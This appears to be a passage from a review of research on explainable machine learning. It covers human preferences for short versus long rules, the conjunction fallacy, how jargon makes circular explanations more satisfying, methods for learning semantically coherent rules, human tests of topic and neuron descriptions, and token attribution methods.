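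Even the better models fitted the larger network poorly. Their correlations with the written explanations were about 0.2, which was not significant at the 5% level. CET gave the same top score to all 38 hypotheses that were enough to produce the event, so it could not distinguish "A" from "B and C". None of the accounts so far easily explains why "B and C" was popular, because "B and C" is both less probable and more complex than "A". Pacer and colleagues also found its popularity surprising. This result suggests that the preference for simple explanations, which looked robust in the medical stories, may not hold everywhere.

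### Long rules and short ones

Algorithms that learn if-then rules from data generally favour short rules, because a rule with enough conditions can fit any handful of cases by chance. Many researchers also assume that shorter rules are easier to interpret, and some measure interpretability by the number of conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues question that assumption. The rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" works well for identifying elephants, but it leaves out that they are heavy and grey and have tusks and big ears. Someone who wants to know what elephants are like would learn more from a longer rule that included these features.

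Earlier evidence was mixed. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, one study found that people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. In another, 100 students judged larger models more understandable when the subject was labour, which they were expected to know about, but less understandable when it was contact lenses. In a third study, medical experts rejected one algorithm's rules as too short. They preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute of the patient, sorted into those for and against the diagnosis.

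Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five crowdsourcing experiments using rules from four datasets, on the edibility of mushrooms, the quality of living in cities, traffic deaths by country and film ratings. They formed 158 pairs of rules, usually a shorter and a longer one that did about equally well on the data. In the mushroom data, for example, the single condition "foul odour" picks out 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, while a rule with five conditions, including a white veil and close gill spacing, picks out 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

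One of the pairs that participants saw was about edible mushrooms:

| | If the mushroom has | then it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | broad gills, **and** a stalk that is smooth above the ring, **and** one ring, **and** a brown spore print | edible |
| Rule 2 | an odour of anise | edible |

Participants marked their preference on the five-point scale, which had "no preference" in the middle, and could add a reason. They lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, worked through the platform CrowdFlower and earned seven US cents per judgement. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz containing pairs of rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, for which the right answer was "no preference". The researchers removed anyone who finished a page in under three minutes. The 390 participants gave 2,958 usable judgements. Of these, 2,056 were preferences between rules,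 and the other 902, from the fourth experiment, were about single attributes or conditions.

The researchers measured the relation between length and preference with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of judgements. Tau is 1 if the rule with the greater length advantage always gets the stronger preference, −1 if it always gets the weaker one, and 0 if there is no relation. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means that the rule with the greater length advantage gets the stronger preference in about 68% of the comparisons and the weaker one in about 32%.

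| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgements in Experiment 1 | Tau for length, Experiment 1 | Tau for length after a check on "and", Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

The first experiment found no preference for shorter rules in any of the four topics. People preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and length made no detectable difference for traffic and films. The mushroom result is the strongest but is based on the fewest rules. The analysis counted each of the 250 judgements separately, although they came from 84 people comparing only ten pairs of rules, so a few unusual rules could account for much of the correlation.

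### Linda and the word "and"

One possible reason people prefer longer rules is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked participants which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

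Psychologists disagree about the cause of the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how much it resembles a typical case. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the description fit her better. Kliegr and colleagues also describe an averaging account, in which people average the probabilities of the two parts. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80% chance that she is a feminist would then put the chance that she is both at 41%, well above 2%. In one experiment, simple averaging accounted for about 49% of the variance in people's answers. When one group of researchers paid participants for correct answers, the share who committed the fallacy dropped from 58% to 33%.

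A third account is that people misread "and". If a man invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, each guest does not have to be both. When researchers asked people to shade a diagram to show how they understood "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", about a quarter shaded everyone in either group. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it makes the rule apply to fewer.

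Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this last account in Experiment 2. They gave new participants the same mushroom and city rules, but added quiz questions in which one rule contained two conditions that could not both be true. To answer correctly, participants had to notice the contradiction and prefer the other rule. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms.

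This suggests that misreading "and" explains part of the effect, but the quiz also changed who took part. The share who failed it rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. The second group may therefore have been more careful as well as clearer about the meaning of "and".

The extra detail in the Linda problem is part of the claim, which it can only make less probable, whereas the extra detail in a rule is part of the condition. "If the mushroom smells of anise and has a brown spore print, it is edible" may well be more reliable than the same rule without the spore print, because the second condition can exclude some poisonous mushrooms. Preferring a longer rule is therefore not a fallacy in itself, but it gave no advantage in these experiments because the researchers had matched the rules in each pair for their performance on the data.

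### Confidence, relevance and recognition

In Experiment 3, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how well the rules performed, which they had not done in the first two experiments. They used the film rules because these pairs differed most in confidence (how often a rule is right when it applies) and support (how many cases back it up). In one pair, both rules predicted bad ratings. The first applied to all English-language films and was right for 518 out of 995, or 52%. The second applied only to those released in 2010 and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%.

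The one-point difference is meaningless, because the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way for the 55 films and 3 points for the 995. People tend to overlook this, a bias known as insensitivity to sample size. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate it with a problem in which participants judge whether a large or a small hospital will have more days on which over 60% of the newborns are boys. The small one will, because small samples vary more, but only 22% of participants in the original experiment got this right, and most thought there would be no difference.

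The same thing happened with the film rules. The tau between a rule's confidence and participants' preference was 0.00 in the group that saw no figures and 0.24 in the group that saw them. Support made no detectable difference in either group, with taus of −0.07 and −0.08 respectively. Each group made only 160 judgements, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect.

This result is discouraging for Kliegr and colleagues' proposal to show counts instead of percentages. In Experiment 3, participants saw the counts alongside the percentages but paid no measurable attention to their size. Kliegr and colleagues also suggest using the support to calculate a margin of error for the confidence. This may work better, because users would not have to work out what a small sample implies.

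Experiment 4 tested whether people prefer rules whose conditions seem relevant. Some participants rated, from 1 to 10, how relevant attributes such as "cap shape" were to whether a mushroom is poisonous. Others judged single conditions, for example whether winning or being nominated for an Academy Award would contribute to a good or a bad film rating, and how strongly. The researchers compared these scores with the preferences from Experiment 1. For the city rules, preference correlated positively with both the average relevance of a rule's conditions (tau = 0.29) and the relevance of its most relevant condition (0.31). For mushroom attributes, preference correlated slightly negatively with average relevance (−0.11) but positively with maximum relevance (0.27).

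So one convincing condition seems enough to make a rule attractive, even if the others are unconvincing. This may also help explain the preference for longer rules, since a rule with five conditions is more likely to include a convincing one than a rule with one condition. The experiment did not separate the two factors. Relevance had no visible effect for traffic deaths, however, where most of the conditions named groups of countries. Such a group may have few accidents even if nothing about the group is a cause. The data on attributes of traffic rules were also very thin, with 35 judgements from six people.

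However, filler can sometimes be harmful. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention the weak evidence effect, which other researchers observed in a study of forensic evidence. Participants given weak evidence of guilt tended to become less convinced that the accused was guilty. A weak extra condition could likewise make a rule less convincing.

The fifth experiment was about familiarity. According to the recognition heuristic, people who compare two things and recognise only one assume that the one they recognise scores higher. Westerners asked whether Hong Kong or Chongqing is larger tend to say Hong Kong, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. People might likewise prefer a rule because it mentions something they have heard of. Fürnkranz and colleagues used PageRank as a proxy for familiarity. A page has a high PageRank if many other pages, especially important ones, link to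 it. They calculated it for the Wikipedia article on each condition in the city, film and traffic rules.

None of the correlations with preference was statistically significant. Those for cities and traffic were in the expected direction, but the largest was 0.07. This is only weak evidence against the recognition heuristic, because a page can be central to Wikipedia without being familiar to a particular participant. Asking participants which conditions they recognised would have been a more direct test.

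### What the rule experiments can show

Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics so that participants would understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. The rules in each pair also performed about equally well, so a consistent preference must come from something other than accuracy, such as the number of conditions or how relevant they sound.

For the same reason, the experiments provide little evidence about how someone who can check a rule would judge it. A mycologist would know whether a smell of anise is a safe sign, and might not care how many conditions the rule had. The participants also had nothing at stake. People deciding whether to eat a real mushroom might have read the word "and" more carefully. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert participants and no psychologist to advise them on the design, and that the results may depend on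 the datasets used. They recommend repeating the experiments in other domains.

Research with other audiences suggests that there is no single preferred length. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that shortens, in three stages, the chains of reasoning produced by a logic-based system for detecting events such as illegal fishing. They showed the results to 123 members of the public and five industry experts. Participants generally preferred the fuller explanations but wanted the lowest-level logical steps removed. They gave lower ratings to explanations padded with common knowledge or unnecessary background. The experts did not need background that some of the public found helpful.

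Blom and colleagues conclude that the main question is which kinds of causes matter to a particular person in a particular context. Their review of earlier work suggests some reasons why the answer varies. One hypothesis is that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. Another is that they take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. These two inferences conflict, and how much weight people give each depends on the subject. In experiments on this second hypothesis, people favoured simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones.

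Long rules also take effort to use, which asking people to choose between two rules about mushrooms does not reveal. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, rules quickly lost their appeal as they grew longer. A few participants suggested showing only the top levels of a rule, or only the part that applied to their own case, with the rest available on request. These participants were thinking about how they would use the rules, which takes more effort than saying which of two looks more convincing.

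Preferences also differ by profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compares four ways to present the same kind of model for loan decisions and online fraud: a compact equation, a simplified rule that gives the direction of each feature's effect, and two simplified rules that use points. People in finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and a points rule in 29%, while AI researchers chose a points rule in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Comprehensibility cannot explain the difference, because with every form, between 92% and 100% of answers about how a feature affected the prediction were correct. The finance staff may have preferred a rule they could pass on to a customer, and the researchers one that looked more like a model, but the figures are not enough to confirm this.

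### Words that seem to fill a gap

A person who cannot check an explanation may still notice that something is missing from it. Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments, with 6,698 participants in total, showing that technical terms can hide such gaps. In the first, people read answers to questions such as why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The answers were circular, only restating what they were supposed to explain. One version was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Another added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves, which is no more informative to someone who doesn't know what a lepton is.

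Participants gave the circular answers without jargon an average satisfaction rating of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding jargon raised the average by 0.68. Replacing some of the ordinary words with jargon raised it by 0.40, even though participants said this made the explanations harder to understand. This should not happen if comprehensibility is a precondition of plausibility, as Fürnkranz and colleagues hold, although satisfaction is not quite the same as acceptance.

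Adding jargon to complete answers, which described each step between cause and effect, made no detectable difference to satisfaction, and replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered it by 0.39. Circular answers with added jargon still scored lower than complete answers without jargon, averaging about 3.5 compared with 4.4, though different groups rated the two.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. In line with this, participants reported fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon, and this difference statistically accounted for part or all of the rise in satisfaction, depending on the experiment. Invented words such as "dryholysis", a variant of "hydrolysis", worked as well. Jargon also made the writer sound like an expert, but it did so for complete explanations as well as circular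 ones, so this effect cannot explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

Jargon might also make circular explanations of a model more satisfying. A lay reader would not be satisfied with "The classifier called the review positive because it found the review positive," but might give a higher rating to "The classifier called the review positive because the embedding had positive sentiment polarity," which is hardly more informative to them. Cruz and Lombrozo raise a similar concern about language models, which may learn to use jargon because people respond well to it. They did not test explanations of model outputs, and they do not think the response to jargon is necessarily irrational. A reader may treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something experts understand, and in several of the experiments jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert.

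Two remedies reduced the effect. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that they could have answered only with the complete explanation. This reduced the advantage of circular explanations with jargon over those without it from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another experiment, participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, which reduced the advantage from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Most people also found that they could not reproduce the jargon. In a subsample of 374 participants who had written high-quality explanations, 78% of the explanations that followed a text with jargon contained none of it.

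## Semantic coherence between the parts of an explanation

Semantic coherence is how closely the parts of an explanation are related in meaning to one another and to what they explain. A reader can accept every part of an explanation and still find the whole odd because the parts seem unrelated. The rule-length experiments suggested that one convincing condition is enough to make a rule attractive, but they did not test whether the conditions also have to be related. Researchers who try to make rules more coherent cite the philosopher Paul Thagard, although his theory is about a different kind of coherence.

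### Thagard's explanatory coherence

In *Explanatory coherence*, Thagard (1989) proposed seven principles for deciding which hypotheses to accept, in science and in everyday life. A hypothesis coheres with statements that it explains or that explain it, with hypotheses that help it explain something, and with hypotheses that offer analogous explanations. Statements that contradict each other are incoherent. Reports of observations have some credibility of their own. A hypothesis is acceptable if it coheres better overall than its competitors.

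*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) compares probabilistic methods with a revised version of the theory of explanatory coherence, which adds a principle about competition between hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis is that the dinosaurs died out because a meteorite struck the earth, and another is that a fall in sea level killed them. Both could be true, but scientists treat them as rivals because each is offered as an explanation of the extinction and neither helps to explain the other.

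Thagard's program ECHO represents each statement as a node in a network. Positive links join statements that cohere, and negative links join statements that contradict each other or compete. Activation spreads from a special evidence node to the observations, and from there to the hypotheses that explain them, while rival hypotheses lower each other's activation. The nodes usually settle at values between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). If the meteorite hypothesis also explained a layer of rare metal in rocks of the right age, it would receive activation from two observations and would probably be accepted over its rivals. The links are weaker when an explanation needs many hypotheses, so ECHO favours simple explanations.

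On Thagard's theory, a meteorite and an extinction cohere because one explains the other, not because the words are related in meaning. A gas leak and a lit match are not very similar, but they cohere because together they explain an explosion. A program that measures only how similar the words are could reject this explanation.

### Three relations in a rule about cities

Fürnkranz and colleagues build on Thagard's theory but also consider meaning. They want the parts of an explanation to cohere with one another, with the thing explained and with background knowledge. Their example is a rule that predicts a high quality of living for a city that has been a European Capital of Culture and has many book publishers.

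- The parts cohere with one another because both conditions are about culture.
- They cohere with the thing explained because culture is part of what makes a city good to live in.
- The whole rule coheres with background knowledge if it contradicts nothing the reader knows about cities. This is the property that Fürnkranz and colleagues call justifiability.

If the rule had the condition that many airlines were founded in the city instead of the one about publishers, its two conditions would no longer belong together. The rule might still fit the reader's background knowledge, since such a city is probably rich and well connected. By contrast, in the occupation classifier described earlier, one concept that counted towards "dentist" consisted of words such as "patel" and "bangalore", which clearly belong together but have no obvious connection with dentistry.

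Fürnkranz and colleagues report, without giving figures, that many people in an earlier study tended to trust coherent rules more. They expect the airline rule to seem less plausible than the publisher rule. The rules they reproduce from the study are a poor test of coherence. The three with high ratings have one condition each, so they have no parts that could clash. The three with low ratings have two, such as at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. People may have disliked the arbitrary numbers, or found airlines irrelevant to the quality of living. A better test would use conditions that people had rated equally relevant when shown separately, and vary only which ones appeared together.

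### Building coherence into a rule learner

An ordinary rule learner does not favour related conditions and may select against them. Cities with many museums usually have many theatres too, so once a rule requires many museums, also requiring many theatres excludes few further cities. A condition about airports may exclude more.

Sometimes, however, several combinations work about equally well. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe rules about unemployment in the French departments. Latitude and longitude make a coherent pair, as do population and area, while latitude and population do not. All of these pairs divide the data similarly, into mainland and overseas departments, so a learner could choose a coherent pair and still perform about as well.

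Gabriel (2014), in *Learning Semantically Coherent Rules*, a bachelor's thesis, modified a rule learner to do this. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) published the approach as a workshop paper with the same title later that year. The learner builds a rule one condition at a time, each time keeping the version with the highest score. When the rule is finished, the learner sets aside the cases it covers and starts another. Gabriel changed the score, which the program now computes in four steps:

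1. It takes the names of the attributes in the rule and looks them up in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links them to broader and narrower terms. If WordNet lacks a name such as "smartphone vendor", the program looks up the separate words.
2. It computes the similarity of each pair of names. If a word has several senses, it uses the pair of senses that are most similar, so it compares "smartphone" with "desktop" in the sense of a computer, not a tabletop.
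3. It combines the similarities into one coherence score for the rule, by taking their mean, minimum or maximum.
4. It adds this to an ordinary score for how well the rule fits the data, giving each a weight.

The similarity measure in the second step depends on how specific the concepts are. If p(*c*) is the probability of meeting concept *c* in a large body of text, the information content of *c* is IC(*c*) = −log p(*c*), so rare concepts have more of it. The similarity of two concepts is

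similarity(*a*, *b*) = 2 × IC(*s*) / (IC(*a*) + IC(*b*))

where *s* is the most specific concept that includes both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 1 in 1,000 for "book", 1 in 10,000 for "magazine" and 1 in 100 for "publication", which includes both. With logarithms to base 10, the information contents are 3, 4 and 2, and the similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. If "bicycle" is as rare as "magazine", and the most specific concept it shares with "book" is "man-made object" with a probability of 1 in 10, the similarity is only 2 × 1 / (3 + 4) = 0.29.

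The final score is

score = (1 − *w*) × fit + *w* × coherence

where *w* is the weight given to coherence. One of the measures of fit that Gabriel used is the Laplace estimate, (*p* + 1) / (*p* + *n* + 2), for a rule that is right in *p* cases and wrong in *n*. The following example applies it to the two city rules, again with invented numbers and with *w* = 0.1.

| Second condition | Right | Wrong | Fit | Coherence | Score |
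|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many airlines founded | 47 | 3 | 0.923 | 0.10 | 0.841 |
| Many book publishers | 45 | 5 | 0.885 | 0.60 | 0.856 |

The airline rule is right 94% of the time and the publisher rule 90%, so an ordinary learner would choose the airline rule. With the coherence score added, the publisher rule scores higher, as it would for any *w* above about 0.07.

### What coherence cost in accuracy

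To make the effect easy to see, Gabriel took a dataset for predicting the party of members of the United States Congress from their votes, and replaced the names of the votes with random labels such as "book", "plant" and "yellow bicycle". Without the coherence score, the first rule combined yellow bicycle, book, journal, plant and blue train, and was right in 89 cases and wrong in none. When coherence had a weight of 10%, the first rule combined yellow bicycle, book, journal and magazine, and was right in 93 cases and wrong in 2. The average coherence of the whole set of rules rose from 25% to 45%.

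This shows that the method works as intended. But the labels had nothing to do with the votes, so the new rules were no more meaningful than the old ones. The coherence score depends entirely on the attributes' names, so renaming them can raise it without changing what the rules do.

Gabriel then tried the method on 31 standard data sets with their original names. The next table gives the accuracy on unseen cases, using the mean similarity and a measure of fit closely related to the Laplace estimate.

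| Attribute names found in WordNet | Data sets | No weight on coherence | 10% weight | 50% weight | 90% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few or none | 14 | 82.4% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 79.0% |
| Some | 7 | 77.8% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| Most | 6 | 66.7% | 67.2% | 67.7% | 67.4% |
| All | 4 | 70.1% | 68.8% | 64.1% | 63.7% |

Gabriel concludes that the coherence score reduces accuracy only slightly, and this is true at a weight of 10%. Averaged over all 31 data sets, coherence rose from 11.8% to 16.6%, while accuracy fell from 76.7% to 76.2%. But the average includes many data sets in which the program could interpret few of the names. In the four where WordNet contained every name, a weight of 50% lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Accuracy on these four hardly changed with another measure of fit, so the loss also depends on how the learner measures fit.

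These results show that a learner can raise its own coherence score, but not that people find the resulting rules more plausible, because nobody judged the rules. Gabriel suggests tests with people as future work.

### Extracting coherent rules from a forest

Gabriel's program learns rules directly from data. A more recent method, CORIFEE-Coh, rewrites rules that other models have already learned. In 2025, Mahya and Fürnkranz, in *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models*, tested it on small random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the output. Their forests usually had between two and four trees, and each tree can be rewritten as a set of if-then rules. CORIFEE-Coh takes these rule sets and the original data as its inputs and produces one new rule set as follows:

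1. It uses WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to draw a graph that connects the attributes to broader concepts.
2. It groups attributes that are close together in the graph.
3. Within each group, it forms rules with a single condition and keeps those that cover enough cases and are right often enough.
4. It merges pairs of rules and keeps a merged rule if a weighted sum of its fit and coherence is high enough. The weight on coherence is called α.
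5. It removes conditions if this does not increase the error rate on a separate set of cases.

CORIFEE-Coh measures the similarity of two concepts by their positions in the graph. The depth of a concept is its distance from the most general concept. The similarity of two concepts is twice the depth of their closest shared ancestor, divided by the sum of their own depths. For example, two concepts at depths 5 and 7 with their closest shared ancestor at depth 4 have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. The coherence of a rule is the average similarity over all pairs of its attributes.

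Mahya and Fürnkranz used four data sets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a hepatitis patient survives, whether a patient has heart disease, and whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. They recommend α = 0.8, which gave these results:

| Data set | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, CORIFEE-Coh | Coherence, forest | Coherence, CORIFEE-Coh | Rules, forest | Rules, CORIFEE-Coh |
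|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.7% | 80.3% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 34,553 | 30 |
| Hepatitis | 90.1% | 87.2% | 0.16 | 0.38 | 5,760 | 11 |
| Heart disease | 83.3% | 80.0% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 70 | 14 |
| Titanic | 75.9% | 71.9% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 272 | 34 |

The hepatitis row comes from the paper's summary, but its detailed results for the same setting give 78.7% for a forest with 50 rules and 77.8% for CORIFEE-Coh. Either way, the new rule sets were more coherent and much smaller, but one to four percentage points less accurate.

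Mahya and Fürnkranz describe the new explanations as more understandable for humans, but they tested this only with the computed score, which the method is designed to raise. If people did prefer the new rules, it might be because there were 30 of them instead of 34,553.

One rule for a high income requires a capital gain of at least $5,119, being married and being a husband. The last two conditions score well because they are related, but "married" adds nothing because every husband is married. Gabriel noticed a similar problem with numerical attributes. When one appears twice in a rule, as an upper and a lower limit, the program compares its name with itself and gives it a perfect similarity of 1. A measure based on similarity rewards repetition, although someone who asks for reasons probably wants each one to add something.

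The experiment also does not show whether the new rules faithfully explain the forest, because Mahya and Fürnkranz report how often the rules are right, not how often they agree with the forest. On the income data, the forest is right 82.7% of the time and the new rules 80.3%. If both figures are for the same cases, the two could agree on anywhere from 63% to 97.6% of them.

### Finding the word that does not belong

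*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a cheap way to test coherence with people. The test was for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Researchers had usually assumed that these groups were meaningful and compared models by how well they predicted the words of new documents.

In the word-intrusion test, participants see six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that participants can't identify it just because it is rare. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone will choose "apple". If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and about one in six will find the intruder. A topic's score is the share of participants who find it.

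Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on articles from *The New York Times* and Wikipedia. Models that predicted new documents better did not reliably produce topics in which people could find the word that did not belong, and some did worse. A model can improve its predictions by learning patterns in how words occur together that no reader would recognise as a subject.

The test has an advantage over ratings because each question has a right answer, so participants don't have to say how coherent a group feels. But it measures only how the parts relate to one another. If someone added "violin" to the list with "patel" and "bangalore", most people would spot it at once, and the concept would get a high score even though the list is a strange reason for calling someone a dentist.

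### Do descriptions match the features inside a network?

Researchers now ask a similar question about the insides of neural networks. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each input. If the images that activate a neuron most strongly all show lizards, a researcher or a program might describe it as a "lizard" neuron. Researchers also describe features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

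One kind of test shows people examples without a description. In a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people looked at the images that activated a neuron most and least, then predicted whether a new image would activate it strongly. As with word intrusion, they could do this only if the images formed a group they could recognise.

Researchers usually test a description of a neuron by showing people the images that activate it most strongly and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this ignores all the other images. If the top images all showed lizards, "animal" would fit them even if the neuron never responded to dogs or birds. "Lizard" would fit them even if the neuron also responded, more weakly, to snakes and garden hoses.

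Oikarinen and colleagues measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of what the description named across a collection of images. Their raters saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that matched the description. Because they did not have to judge the neuron, a description could not score well merely by sounding convincing.

Rare concepts make such a study difficult. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so if one image in 1,000 contains a lizard, a single rater would wrongly mark about 130 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing the most informative images and correcting the estimate for that choice. They also combined the raters' answers with the error rate and a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear. This let them test five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers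 for $720, instead of the $108,000 they estimate it would otherwise have cost.

The best method, Linear Explanations, achieved an average correlation of 0.18 for one classifier and 0.15 for the other when the prior did not use another model's predictions. A correlation of 0.18 means the description accounts for about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater errors probably lowered these correlations, but the descriptions still leave out most of what the neurons do.

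Two of the other methods use large language models to write more detailed descriptions. They did no better overall than simpler methods, with average correlations of 0.16 and 0.07 for one and 0.12 and 0.09 for the other. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the strongest activations. A description may therefore capture exactly what the images that activate a neuron most strongly have in common, but still describe the neuron poorly.

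Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A true description of such a neuron would have to be incoherent, such as "dogs or car doors". In an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, one version of Linear Explanations achieved a correlation of 0.18 on one of the classifiers when it could name only one concept per neuron, and 0.29 when it could combine several (4.4 on average). Some of those concepts were probably related, so the gain does not measure exactly how much accuracy is lost by requiring coherence, but it shows that a single concept often leaves out part of what a neuron responds to.

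Researchers who study the inner workings of models use human judges less often than researchers in related areas of natural language processing. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to the cost and difficulty of labelling polysemantic parts, and to the research community having written explanations mostly for experts. When researchers do use human judges, they most often show them texts that strongly activate a feature and ask whether its description is correct and plausible. This method has the weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues criticise. In other studies, people write several labels for one feature, or judge whether the feature's effect on the model's output matches its description. The last design is closer to a test of faithfulness, because it compares the description with something the feature does.

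### Coherent but false

An explanation can have all three kinds of coherence and still be wrong about the model. The film classifier discussed earlier outputs "positive" whenever a review contains the word "plot". An explanation might say that the output came from praise of the acting, and list "superb", "acting" and "performance" as the words that express it. These words belong together, praise is related to a positive review, and the explanation agrees with what readers know about reviews. But the classifier would have given the same output if the review had called the acting terrible.

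Two explanations can be equally coherent even when at most one of them is true. Suppose a model distinguishes mainland from overseas French departments using only population and area. A rule about latitude and longitude might match its output for every department and be just as coherent as a rule about population and area. To find out which rule describes the model, a researcher would have to change a department's population and area in the input while keeping its coordinates the same, and see whether the output changes.

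## How token attribution differs from an explanation in concepts

Changing the input and checking the output is also the simplest way to compute a token attribution. Suppose the film classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for "The plot is dull but the acting is superb". In leave-one-out attribution, a program deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability falls:

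score of a word = probability for the whole sentence − probability without the word

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | +0.45 |
| but | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| acting | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| dull | 0.90 | −0.10 |

"Superb" pushed the output most strongly towards "positive". "Dull" has a negative score because the classifier is more confident without it.

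### Shapley values and gradients

Leave-one-out attribution fails when either of two words is enough to produce the same prediction, like the adjectives in "superb and moving". If the probability of "positive" is 0.90 with either adjective or both, but 0.30 with neither, removing just one changes nothing, so each scores zero. Shapley values, from game theory, solve this problem by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. Adding "superb" before "moving" raises the probability by 0.60, while adding it after has no effect. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.30, as is that of "moving". An exact calculation requires testing every subset of the words. A nine-word sentence has 512 subsets, and the number doubles with each further word, so programs usually test only a sample.

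A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. Gradient methods leave every token in place and measure how quickly the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. This is fast to compute, but it can miss a word whose complete removal would matter. Integrated gradients, a common variant, adds up the gradients at many steps between a blank input and the real one. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) lists a third family, linear approximations, which fit a weighted sum of the words to the model's behaviour.

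Deletion can also produce strange inputs. Few people would write "The plot is dull the acting is superb", and the classifier may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing "but". Kumar and Ahuja (2026) warn in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that a model can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike any real data, so an attribution that relies on such inputs may be wrong about the original input.

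### What one number per word leaves out

Even if every score is correct, a list of scores does not show how the words combine. A reader knows to give more weight to the second half of the sentence because it follows "but". Suppose that deleting "but" from the sentence without "dull" lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.89. "But" then contributes 0.20 when "dull" is present and 0.01 when it is absent, and a single score cannot show that dependence.

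The scores also do not show how the classifier uses a word. "Superb" could score +0.45 because the classifier treats it as praise of the acting, or because it has learned that favourable reviews tend to contain the word. A developer could test this with "The acting is dull but the popcorn is superb". If the classifier still outputs "positive" with the same confidence, it is probably not connecting the praise with the acting.

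Finally, a list of scores does not specify the foil, the alternative the reader had in mind. Suppose the classifier rates reviews from one to five stars and gives this one four. "Superb" helps explain why it did not give two, but a reader who expected five needs to know about "dull".

### What readers infer from a highlight

Readers often supply the missing information themselves. One way they do this is by attributing human-like intentions to whatever produced a decision, which Jacovi and Goldberg call social attribution. People do this so readily that participants in a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel attributed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes.

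Highlighted text suggests that someone chose what to mark, and readers may naturally guess either of two reasons. The highlight may be a summary, made before the decision and containing everything the decision needed, or it may be evidence, picked out afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model that labels a long, mixed review of a book holder "positive". If the highlight covers many of the review's points, good and bad, a reader can take it as a summary and check whether the label follows. If it covers only the word "nice", it supports the label but doesn't show how the model weighed the complaints.

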